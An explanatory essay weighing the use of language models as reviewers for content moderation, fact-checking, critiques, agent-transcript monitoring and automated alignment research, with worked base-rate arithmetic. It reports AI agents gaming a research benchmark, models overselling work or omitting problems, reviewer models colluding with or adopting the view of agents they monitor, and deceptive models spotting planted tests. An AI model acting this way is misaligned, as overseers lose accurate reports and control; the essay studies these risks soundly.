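# Using language models for AI safety work: the case for and against relying on their judgement

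## The safety tasks given to language models and how success is measured

A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that responds to text with text. Since about 2022, technology companies, government institutes and academic researchers have also used language models for safety work, meaning tasks intended to prevent or find harm from online content or AI systems. People or simpler software used to do most of this work. Moderators looked through reported posts, fact-checkers looked up claims, and engineers read a program's logs to find out what it had done. A reviewer model is a language model that judges content, claims or the work of another AI system. People disagree about how far to rely on its judgement, and much of the disagreement is about test scores, whose meaning depends on how the test was built.

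### How a language model becomes a reviewer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights connecting layers of simple calculating units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one in stages. In pre-training, they run a huge amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, selected sets of examples and with feedback that rewards good answers. The finished model can follow a written instruction about spam or hate speech even though nobody wrote rules about either into it.

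To use a language model as a reviewer, the operator assembles one text, the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the prompt to an instruction, a policy and the content to judge. The content can include context. The sample prompt in the paper, which comes from researchers at Meta, has room for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. For other tasks, the operator replaces the policy with a question or adds search results. The model returns a verdict, often with an estimated probability that the item breaks the policy, and may also give written reasons.

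Much depends on how the policy is worded. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a reviewer model that anyone may download, recommends a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria separating forbidden from permitted content, and a few short examples close to the boundary. It warns against words like "generally" and "usually". It also suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the model can handle policies of about 10,000. The operator also chooses the form of the answer, from a single 0 or 1 to a record with the number of the broken rule, a confidence level and a one- or two-sentence rationale.

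Older moderation software used keyword lists and databases of known files, followed by trained classifiers, which Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates to around 2016. Such a classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, so it must be retrained when the policy changes, whereas the operator of a reviewer model can just edit the policy's text.

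Developers still use classifiers, which are fast and need little compute. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-following model. In some domains, the company runs small classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to the larger model. The two categories also overlap. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models, including Google's ShieldGemma, that developers have turned into classifiers with a fixed list of harms.

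The idea of using models to supervise models took shape in 2022. That August, OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) presented a set of GPT-based classifiers as an example of AI helping people to supervise AI. In December, *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, described training an assistant to be harmless using about ten written principles and no human labels of harmful output. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers, and a model then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. These choices provided the feedback for further training. General-purpose models came to ordinary moderation the following year. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed that policy experts label a small "golden set" of items, have GPT-4 label the same items without seeing the experts' labels, and use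 each mismatch to find where the policy was unclear. Academic studies such as *Watch Your Language* followed. Bernard reports that by 2025 Meta was using language models for a second opinion on some content and TikTok had announced that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), finds language models at every stage of the work, from producing training labels to drafting explanations for users who appeal.

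### Four tasks

Flagging harmful content is the oldest of these tasks. For example, a model is given the sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide and a message saying that the recipient's account is locked and asking for the password. The model outputs the code for phishing, which belongs to the policy's most severe class, the verdict "invalid", and a direction to escalate the case.

In fact-checking, a reviewer model assesses a claim, such as a post's assertion that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model receives the claim, perhaps with search results that include astronauts' accounts, and returns "false" with a sentence of explanation. In some designs, people decide the verdict instead. Bernard describes research by Haiwen Li of MIT in which a model writes community notes, the short corrections that some platforms attach to doubtful posts, and human volunteers rate them.

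A third task is to write critiques, which explain what is wrong with a piece of work to help a person or model judge it. In an example from Bai and colleagues, an assistant has recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. Asked to identify anything harmful or illegal in that answer, the model objects that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Most people would notice this without help, but critiques matter more for long computer programs or technical arguments. They are one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided.

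The newest of the four tasks is reading transcripts. An AI agent is a model that does a job in many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer, and a transcript is the record of its actions and written reasoning during one run. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the input is the transcript of an agent that had to write code and pass a set of tests, where the tests might contradict the instructions. The reviewer model must end its answer with "cheating" or "legit", and any tampering with the tests counts as cheating. Some questions are simpler, such as the example in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documentation, which asks whether the assistant refused the user's request, yes or no. The usual reason for using a model is the number of transcripts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, turned to model reviewers to look for cheating because having people read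 every transcript was not feasible. The UK AI Security Institute also uses transcripts to learn why an agent failed, since a bug or a refusal can look like a lack of ability.

### Identifying a problem and reasoning about it

All four tasks draw on two abilities, identification and reasoning. Identification means telling whether something is a violation, an error or a case of cheating. Reasoning means working out why, and what follows. For example, labelling the message about the locked account as spam takes identification. It takes reasoning to work out that the request for a password makes it fraud, that the policy ranks fraud above advertising, and that the case therefore needs escalation.

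A model's verdict can be right when its reasoning is wrong, and vice versa. A model might flag a death threat only because the threat contains a swear word, in which case it will also flag a football fan who swears in delight. Or it might apply the policy correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because the prompt left out the earlier half of a conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that lets the operator choose between a quick verdict, suited to a front-line filter, and a mode that first writes a short chain of reasoning applying the policy.

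Identification is much easier to measure than reasoning, because a tester can compare each verdict with a reference label, the answer, usually from trained people, that counts as correct. Reasoning has no such reference answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a compiler can check a computer program and mathematicians can often check a proof step by step, but moderation has no tool for checking the steps between policy and verdict. Researchers instead grade the reasoning against a list of criteria, often with another model as the grader, or test whether people who read it then judge better.

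### Counting errors when harm is rare

Four measures describe how well a model identifies violations:

- Recall is the share of real violations that the model flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low.

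Recall is measured only on harmful items, and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision depends on both groups, so it varies with the base rate, which is the share of all examined items that are violations. Violations are rare in real traffic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled a full day of Twitter posts from September 2022 in eight languages and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Some harms are rarer still. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI.

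If 3,000 of 1,000,000 posts are harmful, which is close to the rate on Twitter, a model with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will catch 2,700 of the harmful posts. It will also flag 5% of the 997,000 harmless ones, which is 49,850. Only 2,700 of the 52,550 flagged posts are harmful, so precision is about 5%.

Testers often use sets in which half the items are harmful, because a small random sample would contain almost nothing to find. On such a set the same model looks excellent:

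| Base rate | Harmful posts per million | Caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 0.3% (worked example) | 3,000 | 2,700 | 49,850 | 5.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.04% (self-harm prompts) | 400 | 360 | 49,980 | 0.7% | 0.01 |

Nothing about the model changes from row to row. The general relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

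and at low base rates the second term in the divisor swamps the first. For even half of the flags to be correct in the worked example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.27%. A reader who meets a high F1 score should therefore ask what share of the test items were harmful.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even more misleading. The model in the example is right about 95% of the time, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.7% of the time. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited their human annotators, who could agree with the auditors very often simply because most items were harmless. They switched to small samples with many likely violations and computed an F1 score for each category of harm.

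An operator who has scores as well as verdicts can trade one kind of error for another. Raising the threshold for flagging an item usually raises precision but can lower recall. The operator can also use the scores for triage, ranking items so that people examine the most suspicious first. A precision of 5% may be tolerable for triage, but a system that automatically deleted every flagged post would remove 49,850 harmless ones. Some reviewer models do not supply a usable score. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.1 returned only one label per tweet, so they could not use its output to rank the tweets. Liu and colleagues found that when a model reasons before answering, its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because the written reasoning often already contains the conclusion. They addressed this by having the model reason through the same item many times and averaging the results.

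### Where reference labels come from

All these figures depend on the reference labels being correct, and producing those labels is slow. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. For the Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and took the majority answer. The lead researcher then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful. Such checks are worthwhile because harmful posts are rare. In the worked example, if just 0.3% of the harmless posts were mislabelled as harmful, about half the posts labelled "harmful" would be harmless.

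Trained people often disagree. The Twitter annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the eight languages, kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The annotators in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) had three rounds of training and still scored only 0.56 for toxicity on a comparable scale. Working moderators also disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was disputed. Those communities were mostly political or controversial, and almost half of the disputed cases involved a bot moderator, so the figure overstates how often human moderators disagree across Reddit as a whole.

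Dataset builders turn conflicting answers into one label in several ways. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority and 27 that brought in additional annotators. Nine discarded the disputed items, which leaves only the easier cases in the test. For Reddit data, Alipour and colleagues treated the last action taken as correct.

Careless labelling can make a reviewer model look less accurate than it is. If each of three annotators independently picks the right one of two labels 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and a flawless reviewer model would appear to be wrong on about one item in ten. But carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their differences and accepted many of the rival answers as equally correct. They attributed most of the remaining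 differences to differing but valid interpretations. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, the two had highlighted substantially overlapping words as their evidence but drawn the line in different places. When a reviewer model departs from the majority label on a post like that, it is marked wrong, although one of the trained annotators may have given the same answer.

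## The case for relying on language models

The case for relying on reviewer models can hold even if the models make mistakes, because trained annotators often disagree with one another, and the realistic alternative to a model's verdict may be a hurried human verdict or none at all. Much of the case comes from companies that develop the models. The most general argument appears in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which the AI safety researcher Jan Leike published while he was at OpenAI. He has since moved to Anthropic. Each of the five arguments below depends on a testable factual claim.

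### 1. There is more material than people can read

People can't read all the posts, claims and agent transcripts now produced, so they miss any harm in the ones they don't read. A language model can read them all, so even a mediocre one will find some of this harm.

The earlier example of a million posts, 3,000 of them harmful, shows how strong this argument can be. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each post would need about 2,800 hours to read them all. The model flags 52,550 posts, which the moderator can read in 146 hours, finding 2,700 harmful ones. Reading posts at random for 146 hours would turn up about 158. So even though 95% of the model's flags are wrong, the moderator finds 17 times as many harmful posts in the same time. The real advantage is smaller, because platforms also use reports from users to find harmful posts.

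The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, report that executives and researchers want AI to help investigate and stop rogue agents, which act faster than people alone can respond. Days earlier, their outlet Axios had reported that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, when the public knew of only dozens. Developers now use language models to review their own agents. Anthropic's model Claude does most of the company's transcript reading, according to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

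The case for relying on language models depends on the factual claim that their recall and false-positive rates remain acceptable on real traffic and transcripts. If a model misses most of the serious cases, its operator may believe that someone has checked the material when in effect nobody has.

### 2. A model can apply a policy written this morning

A reviewer model needs no retraining when the policy changes, so its operator can respond to a new scam by editing a paragraph of the policy. OpenAI based its 2023 proposal for moderating content with GPT-4 on this advantage, and said the method cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

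In this method, policy experts and GPT-4 separately label the same small set of examples. The experts ask GPT-4 to explain each label that differs from theirs, look for an ambiguity in the policy that might have caused the difference, and rewrite that passage. GPT-4 then labels the examples again, and the process repeats until the experts are satisfied with the policy. Suppose a policy forbids promoting gambling, and GPT-4 flags an advertisement for a school raffle that the experts had allowed. It explains that people are paying to enter a game of chance. The experts notice that the policy doesn't define gambling, and they add an exception for charity raffles. If there are many posts to label, the operator can use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

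In this arrangement, the platform's staff decide what to forbid. OpenAI contrasted it with Constitutional AI, which in its view relies mainly on the model's own judgement of what is safe. The argument therefore depends on the model reading accurately, but not on it having good values.

It does require that the model follow the text it is given, even where the text differs from ideas of harm the model picked up in training. OpenAI described language models as sensitive to fine differences in wording, but also warned of biases from training and advised people to keep checking the output. Experts can revise a policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on a small set of examples, but that agreement doesn't show whether it will follow the policy on other posts. Semafor interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems, Lilian Weng, in August 2023 and reported that the company had found GPT-4 did better than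 moderators with light training but worse than experienced ones.

### 3. Models apply one standard and spare people the worst material

Two moderators may read a rule differently, and one may take longer to adjust when it changes. They also get tired. A model receives the same policy text every time and doesn't become more careless over the day, so people who post similar things should get similar treatment.

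The work can also harm the people who do it. A Semafor article recounts a *Time* magazine investigation into workers in Kenya whom OpenAI paid to label text describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture. Some of them said the work had traumatised them. The article argues that sparing people such material would be a reason to use a computer even if people were still slightly better at moderation.

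However, those workers were labelling text so that software could block it automatically. Automation had moved the exposure from moderators to labellers. OpenAI's later method needs far fewer labelled examples, but it leaves the hardest cases to people. Whether total exposure falls depends on how many of those cases there are.

The claim about consistency can also be tested by checking whether a model gives the same verdict when someone rewords or translates a post. Even a perfectly consistent model could be wrong, and if it misapplies a rule, it will make the same mistake on every similar post, whereas a tired moderator's slip affects only one.

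### 4. Checking is often easier than producing

For many tasks, judging finished work takes less skill and time than producing it. Most safety work consists of judging. A model might therefore be useful for checking work it could not have done itself.

Leike supports the first premise with examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. In computer science, most researchers believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but hard to find. Leike's most detailed example is the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Chance could explain much of this agreement, since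 two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, but the reviewers beat that level with about a hundredth of the authors' effort.

Leike also gives exceptions: it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature, and it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Two further limits matter more for safety work. First, an author who wants to hide a flaw can make checking much harder. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor (a hidden weakness) in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the training code. Second, a reviewer who suspects that code is dangerous cannot simply run it to see what happens. Leike concedes that it could then be easier to rewrite the code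 from scratch than to find the flaw.

The case for relying on language models is clearest in mathematics, where software can check their proofs. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language, and a program then checks that every step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally verify everything. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The code was 13 million lines long, but nobody had to read it all to know that the steps were valid. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician who writes the Xena blog ran out of memory on a first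 attempt to compile the code, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Somebody still has to read the statement of the theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles as a statement, but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Of 290 results with such code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Reading the statement can take a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means.

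Lean is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, so its success is evidence for Leike's general principle but little evidence of how well language models check work. A moderator or a reader of transcripts has no such program. For safety work, researchers need to test whether a language model can find flaws in work beyond its own ability, including flaws the author tried to hide.

### 5. Reviewers improve as models improve

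Supervision by people alone would fall behind AI systems, because people do not get much better at reading code from one year to the next. Reviewer models improve along with the systems they check, since both come from the same research. Weng told Semafor that GPT-3 had not been powerful enough to moderate reliably and that the ability emerged with GPT-4. On this view, operators can upgrade a reviewer model whenever the agents it checks get better.

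Leike combines this with the previous argument in a method called recursive reward modelling. People first train a model to help them evaluate a task. With its help, they can give reliable feedback on a harder task and so train a model to do it, which can then help them evaluate an even harder one. If checking work is easier than producing it, a person with an AI assistant should have the advantage over an AI system about as capable as the assistant. Leike does not expect this to work indefinitely, but it only has to work long enough to supervise a lot of AI safety research.

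A reviewer can improve every year and still fall behind if the systems it reviews get better at making convincing mistakes faster than it gets better at catching them. Leike was worried by an early result in which the gap between the flaws a model could detect and those it would point out in a critique did not shrink as models grew.

### The proposal to automate alignment research

Some people who accept these arguments go further and propose that models do much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Leike presented this as a modest goal. People would build an automated researcher good enough to speed up progress and spend their own time evaluating its work, rather than solving the whole problem themselves.

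*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a more careful version of this argument. AI systems may soon do much of the work of developing more capable AI. If safety research still depended on people, who are slow and few, they would probably run out of time unless developers held back. So Carlsmith aims for AI labour that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Anyone able to build the superintelligence could therefore build the automated researchers first and use their help with the rest. People could keep control by evaluating the research as it appeared and stepping in when they found a problem.

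Some research is harder to evaluate than others. Sometimes a single number measures progress, such as how often a model cheats. Much alignment research is more like biology, where experts interpret experiments and usually come to agree. But some of it is conceptual, such as working out an overall safety strategy, and there people can only think and argue. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a weak record on such questions. He would automate the experimental research first, then use a great deal of it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For instance, researchers could give physicists who know little string theory an AI that is good at it, and test whether the physicists can use the AI to reproduce recent results that were not in its training data.

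The plan also requires that the AI systems not be scheming (secretly undermining the research to gain power), or that people find a way to get good work out of them even if they are. Developers must set aside enough time, staff and computing power as well. Carlsmith thinks any of these conditions could plausibly go unmet, but that the plan is still worth attempting.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested language models on a research problem where progress can be measured with a score. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five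 days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but it produced no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Some agents also gamed the test. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher (Anthropic, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

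In a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents were given ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small models, including deception and flattery of the user. They found methods that worked for all ten, even on tests they had not seen. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the ten, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal each time. However, the agents could try about 150 methods and refine them, while the researchers could not revise their proposals. Anthropic also reports a trial relevant to the fifth argument, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, after Anthropic's full safety training, had closed 72%.

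All these experiments used problems that a computer could score, but the proposal as a whole depends on people and models recognising good research where no such score exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on such tasks, AI agents could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. In January 2026 Leike admitted that his team had made little progress on hard tasks of this kind, despite working on them for much of 2025, but he was more optimistic than ever. He argued that people would still be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, and that they could make up for its poor judgement by having it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

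## The case against relying on language models

Some critics object to mistakes that a better model might not make, such as misreading a dialect. Others would object even if a model's verdicts were nearly always right, because people couldn't tell whether its reports were honest or because nobody would have to answer for its decisions. Critics of automated moderation mostly accept that platforms will keep using it, and argue about the terms of its use. The most sweeping doubts come from people who expect AI to become far more capable than its makers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

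### 1. The supervisor needs supervising too

People supervise an AI agent because they can't be sure it will do what they want. They can't be sure of a model that reviews the agent's work either, because developers make it by the same methods. A second reviewer model could check the first, but it would need checking too. Eventually, either a person has to do the checking or people have to trust a model that nobody has checked.

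Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2026), comes close to this argument in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*. He disputes the common reassurance that if an AI system goes rogue, people will have plenty of AI on their own side. He cites an investigation by the research nonprofit METR in which reviewer models sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. But his claim is narrower than his title suggests, because he writes only that monitoring AI with AI falls short "today", and better models could overcome that objection. He hopes the tools will be much better in a year and calls for investment, which may have to come from governments.

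Using one AI to check another's work could fail if the two collude. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines one AI checking another's design for microscopic machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could bind itself to share the universe with any checker that approved the design. A clever enough checker could verify that the promise was binding, and the two would then work together against the people who had set one to check the other. Yudkowsky says this takes more than human-level intelligence, so it isn't an argument against the reviewer models now in use.

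Defenders of reviewer models can reply that a reviewer needs less trust than an agent, because a reviewer that can only answer "cheating" or "legit" can't do damage directly, as an agent with access to a company's servers can. The operator can also choose an older, weaker model less capable of elaborate deception, and test it in advance on transcripts with known violations. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child could limit the manager's authority or knowledge, or could have the candidates criticise one another and then need to verify only some basic facts.

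On this view, the regress ends at a test that people can run themselves. But a weaker reviewer, though easier to trust, is also easier to fool. It may share blind spots with the agent, and the test covers only the kinds of violation the testers thought of.

### 2. Errors fall on unusual cases, and the average hides them

Suppose 95% of the harmless posts on a platform are in English and 5% are in Arabic, and a model wrongly flags 1% of the English ones and 20% of the Arabic ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 1.95%, which looks tolerable, yet more than half of the wrongly flagged posts are in Arabic.

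Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, believe that real systems behave like this. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), they call such failures "a predictable consequence" of automating judgements about language, culture and identity. One cause is that some languages have little training data. In the second part of their series, they cite a Center for Democracy and Technology report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for languages and dialects such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because the builders had hired too few annotators who spoke them. Bad labels make tests of the model unreliable as well as the model itself, so the operator may not notice its errors. Some legitimate posts also resemble forbidden ones. For example, a video that documents a war crime can look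 like extremist propaganda.

Models can also miss disguised harm. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission by CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption reads "6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". CyberWell says platforms need to know whether language models can interpret such posts, but doesn't report that they fail on this one.

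Much of the evidence that York and McSherry present is about older software. Their most striking figure, from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, is that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that 77% of all harmless Arabic posts were deleted. Language models may avoid some of these errors because they can consider context. In an experiment Bernard describes, models confused posts that used hateful language with posts that only mentioned it, but having them reason step by step substantially reduced the false-positive rate.

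The other reply is that people err unevenly too. In March 2024 Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, told a Harvard audience that outsourced moderators were ineffective. According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, he blamed low pay, inadequate training and the trauma of the work. Willner was developing small AI models for moderation, so he had an interest in the matter. Still, a fair test has to compare the model with the moderator who would actually have read the post, and if the post is in Maghrebi Arabic, that moderator might not know the dialect. York and McSherry accept that models could become more precise with training, though they think it is too early to say. Better models would do more to answer this objection than the other four, provided that somebody pays for good labels in each language and reports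 each language's scores separately.

### 3. A model may misreport, and its readers may be unable to tell

When a reviewer model reports no violations in material that nobody else has read, the report looks the same whether the material contained none, the model only skimmed it, or the model found a violation and left it out.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI that understands its situation can deliberately deceive people by choosing its outputs for their effect on readers, and can even hide how much it understands. Good behaviour is then weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest system would also behave well while people were watching. Training might encourage such deception, because human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a model that learns to earn high ratings may learn to exploit them.

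A model can also mislead its readers without planning to. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that current models often oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt is drawing on personal experience rather than measurements, but sees this behaviour mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check, and reading thousands of transcripts is such a task.

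An operator can check the model's report. If the model must quote the passage behind every flag, a person can look it up in seconds. That exposes invented violations but not omitted ones. To estimate the omissions, the operator can add transcripts with known violations and count how many the model reports. A careless model will miss some of them, while a deceptive one could pass only if it could distinguish the planted violations from the real ones.

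More capable models might make fewer careless mistakes, but they might also be better at recognising cases planted to test them. Greater ability therefore doesn't settle whether their reports are honest. People also need evidence of how a model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being tested.

### 4. A model can't answer for its verdicts

When trained annotators disagree about whether a post is hateful, there may be no correct answer for a model to find. People may still accept a decision they dislike if someone with the authority to make it has applied a published rule, given reasons and agreed to hear an appeal. It also matters that the decision-maker has something to lose, as a moderator does who can be fired for abusing the job. Nobody can punish a model in any way that matters to it, so the argument goes that nobody is responsible if the model decides.

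York and McSherry quote Rachel Griffin's view that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible", and conclude that platforms need ways to correct the mistakes they are bound to make. They want platforms to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, and have human moderators decide appeals promptly. They also want lawmakers not to force platforms to automate. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says platforms have frequently refused to give details of their automation or have made misleading statements about it.

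*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that researchers have put too much effort into accuracy. In easy cases, a language model's greater accuracy may not be worth the extra delay and cost. In hard cases, accuracy matters less than whether people regard the process as legitimate. The paper therefore recommends other uses for the models, such as finding context for human reviewers and helping users take part in the process.

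A company is arguably responsible for a language model's moderation decisions, just as it is for those of outsourced moderators whose names users never learn. Models might make companies easier to hold to account, because an operator can ask a model for reasons every time, whereas most platforms explain removals badly or not at all. Just Security suggests that outsiders could then audit moderation far more easily. But this assumes that the reasons a model gives are a reliable guide to how it reached its decision.

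Holding the company responsible also takes human work. In the earlier example of a million posts, automatic deletion would remove 49,850 harmless ones. If a tenth of their authors appealed and a moderator spent two minutes on each appeal, the appeals would take 166 hours, which is longer than the 146 hours a moderator would need to read every flagged post before deleting anything.

A more accurate model would reduce the number of appeals, but some people would still object to having a machine judge them. Bernard reports that Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School has found a "trust deficit" towards automated moderation in studies published since 2022. A more accurate model can also do more harm if the policy it enforces is bad. Just Security warns that governments could use faster and more reliable moderation to silence dissenters. A human moderator might refuse to apply such a policy or tell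 a journalist about it.

### 5. A cheap check creates false assurance

Adding a check can do harm even when it finds some problems, because people change their behaviour once the check exists. Managers see a report on every item and decide that they need fewer readers, though those readers were the people most likely to notice when the check was failing.

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a month, of which 20 record a serious incident. Staff read 1,000 at random and find two incidents on average, so they can estimate a total of about 20. The company then buys a reviewer model that reads every transcript and catches half the incidents. It reports ten, five times as many as the staff found, and the company reassigns the staff. The company now finds more incidents, but without the random sample it cannot tell that the model misses another ten.

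York and McSherry describe something similar happening on social media. When the pandemic began in 2020, platforms suddenly had fewer human moderators and relied more on automation. The EFF warned at the time that emergency measures often outlast the emergency, and automated moderation did become permanent. York and McSherry also quote Human Rights Watch on the removal of videos that might have been evidence of serious crimes. Nobody can tell how much has been lost, because the loss goes unnoticed.

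The company in the example could instead have its staff read 1,000 of the transcripts the model had cleared. This is a good remedy, but the incidents are rare. With ten missed incidents among almost 10,000 cleared transcripts, there is about a 35% chance that the staff will find none of them in a given month, so they would need to combine several months of results before drawing any conclusion.

Having staff check a sample of transcripts becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If the model missed only one incident a month and staff read a tenth of the transcripts, they would find a missed incident about once every ten months, and their manager might reasonably question whether the checks were worthwhile. If the checks ended and the company later changed its agents in a way that caused the model to miss far more incidents, nobody would be reading the transcripts that showed this.

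### Doubts about automating alignment research

Unnoticed failure is central to Wentworth's case against handing alignment research to AI. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who delegate alignment research would be in the client's position. They wouldn't know what to ask for, whether they had received it, or which expert to believe.

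In an example from Wentworth, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. Researchers examine the model's internal workings and find that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss is relieved that it isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer isn't an assessment of the plan. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, which they can't do when a problem goes unnoticed. Wentworth advises people to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding would help them catch mistakes.

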